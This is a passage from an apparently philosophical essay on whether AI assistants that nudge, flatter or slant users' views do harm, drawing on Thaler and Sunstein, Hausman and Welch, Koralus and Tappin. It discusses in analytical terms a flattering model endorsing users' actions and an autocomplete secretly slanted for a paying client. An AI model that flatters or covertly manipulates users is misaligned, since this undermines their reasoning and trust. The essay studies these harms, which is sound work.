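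But for Thaler and Sunstein, as for Alfour, the fact that some influence is unavoidable is a reason to choose it with care, not to stop worrying about it. Of the three ways of arranging the food, they reject the random and malicious ones, and say that planners should avoid "random, arbitrary, or harmful effects". Their cafeteria example shows that influence is inevitable, but they exaggerate when they treat paternalism as inevitable too. They define a policy as paternalistic if it aims to make the people it influences better off, and neither the random arrangement nor the malicious one has that aim.

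Thaler and Sunstein's advice on how to choose an arrangement is harder to apply to an assistant. When planners can't measure people's welfare directly, they suggest following what most people would pick if they had to choose, requiring an explicit choice, or adopting the arrangement that the fewest people opt out of. They admit that the majority's choice may depend on the starting point. A pension default affects one decision in this way, but an assistant can shape someone's preferences over thousands of conversations, so a low opt-out rate may mean only that the assistant has led its users to like the arrangement.

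The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch think that a moral difference between deliberate and accidental influence is missing from the inevitability argument. *In Defense of Intentionally Shaping People’s Choices*, which takes the opposite side, quotes their view that calculated shaping "still imposes the will of one agent on another", even when the person's unshaped choice would have been just as open to error. Gingerich (2015) reports in *The Political Morality of Nudges in Healthcare* their argument that nudges may threaten people's control over their own choosing. Collins, in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*, quotes their comparison of a driver whom the law forces to wear a seat belt with someone who brushes his teeth because of a subliminal message. They say the driver has at least chosen to wear the belt, if only from a limited set of options, whereas the other person has not chosen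 to brush his teeth.

Suppose two autocomplete tools both favour the congestion charge, one because of an accident in its training data and the other because a client paid for the slant. Both might shift the views of the student in case 2 equally. On Hausman and Welch's view, the client has also imposed its will on him, so he has a complaint against the client. This explains why manipulation seems worse than an accident with the same effect, but it is less helpful with dependence or flattery that nobody planned, because there may be no will to object to.

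The complaint would still hold if the student reasoned well. Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, argues that people can reason well while being nudged, but that this creates its own opportunity for manipulation, because a designer can rely on them to guide themselves towards the designer's ends. The client can likewise get what it wants from a student who reasons well, as long as he is reasoning about the arguments it has selected.

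### What changes at AI scale

In *The philosophic turn for AI agents*, a paper from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, Koralus (2025) disputes that nudges are inevitable in any interesting sense. Researchers find it hard to produce reliable framing effects, and many rewordings of a choice lead to about the same results. One analysis Koralus cites found no evidence that nudges work after correcting for journals' preference for positive findings. Sunstein keeps the inevitability claim true by counting even a full moon as part of the "architecture" of a romantic decision. Koralus replies that one could equally call uncharted rainforest a kind of garden architecture, but accepts that people need some defaults because they can't think about every choice.

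The larger disagreement is about what happens when an AI system does the nudging. A warning label on a sugary drink affects one purchase, and everybody can see it. Koralus thinks that assistants differ in ways that matter:

- They can influence almost any decision, not just the few that a government has chosen to target.
- They can personalise the influence. If one person sees a warning and her neighbour doesn't, they lack the shared experience they would need to object together. At the extreme, everyone might get only a general notice that the AI "may contain nudges in the public interest", which would be about as useful as a cookie banner.
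- They work from a built-in model of how the world is. People who decide through such a system get fewer chances to discover that the model is wrong.
- They may shape the standards by which people later decide whether to keep using them, since people partly discover their values by making decisions.

The point about discovering errors is the most original. Koralus argues that science and markets are valuable more for how they adapt than for what they have produced so far. They adapt because many people try different things and respond to the results. A default that is good today may be bad in twenty years, and by then people may have lost the habit of questioning it. So users need to be able to notice if an assistant's advice stops making them better off.

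Koralus is perhaps too generous to decentralisation. Scientific fields follow fashions and markets have bubbles, and Koralus concedes in a footnote that decentralisation guarantees neither openness nor truth. The argument is also mainly about centrally controlled systems, so it would be weaker if people used many assistants with truly different habits. However, today's models make correlated errors, which suggests that having several companies isn't enough to provide that variety.

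Koralus thinks people will increasingly need AI advice and doesn't want them to give it up. He proposes assistants that behave like good philosophy tutors. Such a tutor influences her students a great deal, but mostly by raising questions they hadn't considered, and a new student may not know the tutor's own views. The aim is for the student to reach a judgement he would keep if he considered a suitable range of further questions. A food delivery app that shows a hurried customer "what's most popular today" fails this test if he orders for fear of missing out and wouldn't have done so on reflection.

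The test gives a reason to treat some influences as better than others even though all of them come from outside. It is hard to apply because somebody has to decide which questions are suitable, and Koralus acknowledges that manipulators can use questions too. But if an assistant asked the student in case 2 how the charge would affect people who can't avoid driving, he would be better able to judge the charge than if the assistant only finished his sentences in favour of it.

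### Compared with what

The best surviving version of the sceptic's argument leaves out capture. If people will always be under some influence, then the harm an assistant does depends on which influence it replaces. *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, a 2026 essay by Ben Tappin, makes this case. Tappin, one of the researchers behind the large persuasion study by Hackenburg and colleagues, doesn't claim the idea is new. Medical researchers usually test a new drug against the existing treatment, because that is what patients would otherwise have received, and a drug that looks better than a placebo can still look worse than that treatment.

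Tappin applies this to the evidence from Cheng and colleagues that a flattering model does harm. The comparison group talked to a model instructed to regard their behaviour as unreasonable and morally unacceptable, and hardly anyone has a friend who would do that. The finding that models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did was also based on a comparison with Reddit posters and advice columnists. Someone who doesn't ask an assistant about a quarrel will more likely talk to a spouse or a friend, who may well flatter them more than the assistant does.

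The same pattern appears in other research that Tappin reviews.

| What researchers measured | Compared with | How chatbots did |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness after 15 minutes | Watching YouTube, or sitting alone with one's thoughts | Better |
| | Talking to a stranger online | About the same |
| Accuracy of beliefs about crime and vaccines | No information | Better |
| | Searching the internet oneself | About the same |
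| Accuracy of beliefs about science | Material written by experts | Mixed |
| Political persuasion | No message | Much more persuasive |
| | A written message | More persuasive, by a smaller margin |
| | A video advertisement | Mixed |

Most of the accuracy studies used older models, so today's assistants may do better. None of the loneliness studies compared using an assistant with spending time with friends or family, which is what people most worry assistants will replace.

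A made-up example shows how much the comparison can matter. Suppose that 40% of people who are at fault in a quarrel apologise after talking to an assistant. The figure is 35% for those who talk to a friend, 45% for those who think it over alone, and 60% for those who ask an impartial stranger. Against the stranger, the assistant looks terrible, at 20 points worse. But the right comparison for society is with what its users would actually have done. If 60% of them would have asked a friend, 30% would have thought it over alone and 10% would have asked a stranger, then without the assistant

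0.6 × 35 + 0.3 × 45 + 0.1 × 60 = 40.5

per cent would have apologised, and the assistant makes almost no difference. If half of them would have asked a stranger, 30% would have thought it over alone and only 20% would have asked a friend, the figure without it is 50.5%, and the assistant does real damage.

Tappin's argument shows that an experiment comparing two versions of an assistant can't establish that assistants in general are bad for people. It also means both sides need evidence. Someone who says assistants are harmless because people have always had flattering friends needs to show that assistants replace those friends rather than solitary thought or a blunt colleague. Researchers have little evidence about what assistants replace. They have found that people click through to websites less when an AI summary appears, and they have surveyed people about whether they would take personal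 matters to an assistant. But online records don't show what people would have done offline, and people's reports of their own habits are often unreliable.

The right comparison also depends on who is asking, as Tappin acknowledges. A developer deciding whether to release a more flattering model should compare it with the less flattering one, which is roughly what Cheng and colleagues did. An assistant that does no more harm than a bad friend may still do harm that its developer could easily have prevented. The EU's ban on manipulative AI depends on whether people made a decision they would not otherwise have made, but Tappin finds no definition of "otherwise" in the law or its guidelines. It might mean without any AI, with a different version of the same AI, or with whatever other information the person would have found.

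Comparing outcomes also can't show whether someone has wronged the user. The client who paid to slant the student's autocomplete can't excuse himself by pointing out that the student would otherwise have read a slanted newspaper. Tappin partly allows for this by separating the quality of persuasion from its size. He says that a chatbot that changes votes with accurate evidence and reasonable arguments isn't obviously harmful, and that one that misleads people should have to do better than the average political advertisement, which is full of spin.

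Comparing individual users with and without an assistant would also miss harms that appear only in a population, such as people's errors becoming less independent and so cancelling out less.

Finally, the alternatives to an assistant change as more people use one. Tappin notes that once nearly everyone does, the friend someone would have called may be busy talking to a bot. The friend may also have changed. In the example, suppose that friends pick up the assistant's habit of taking people's side, and the share of people who apologise after talking to a friend falls from 35% to 25%. The figure without the assistant then drops from 40.5% to 34.5%. The assistant now seems to make people more willing to apologise, but only because it has influenced their friends, since its own answers haven't changed. To detect this, researchers would need measurements from before the friends changed, or a group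 of people whose friends don't use assistants.
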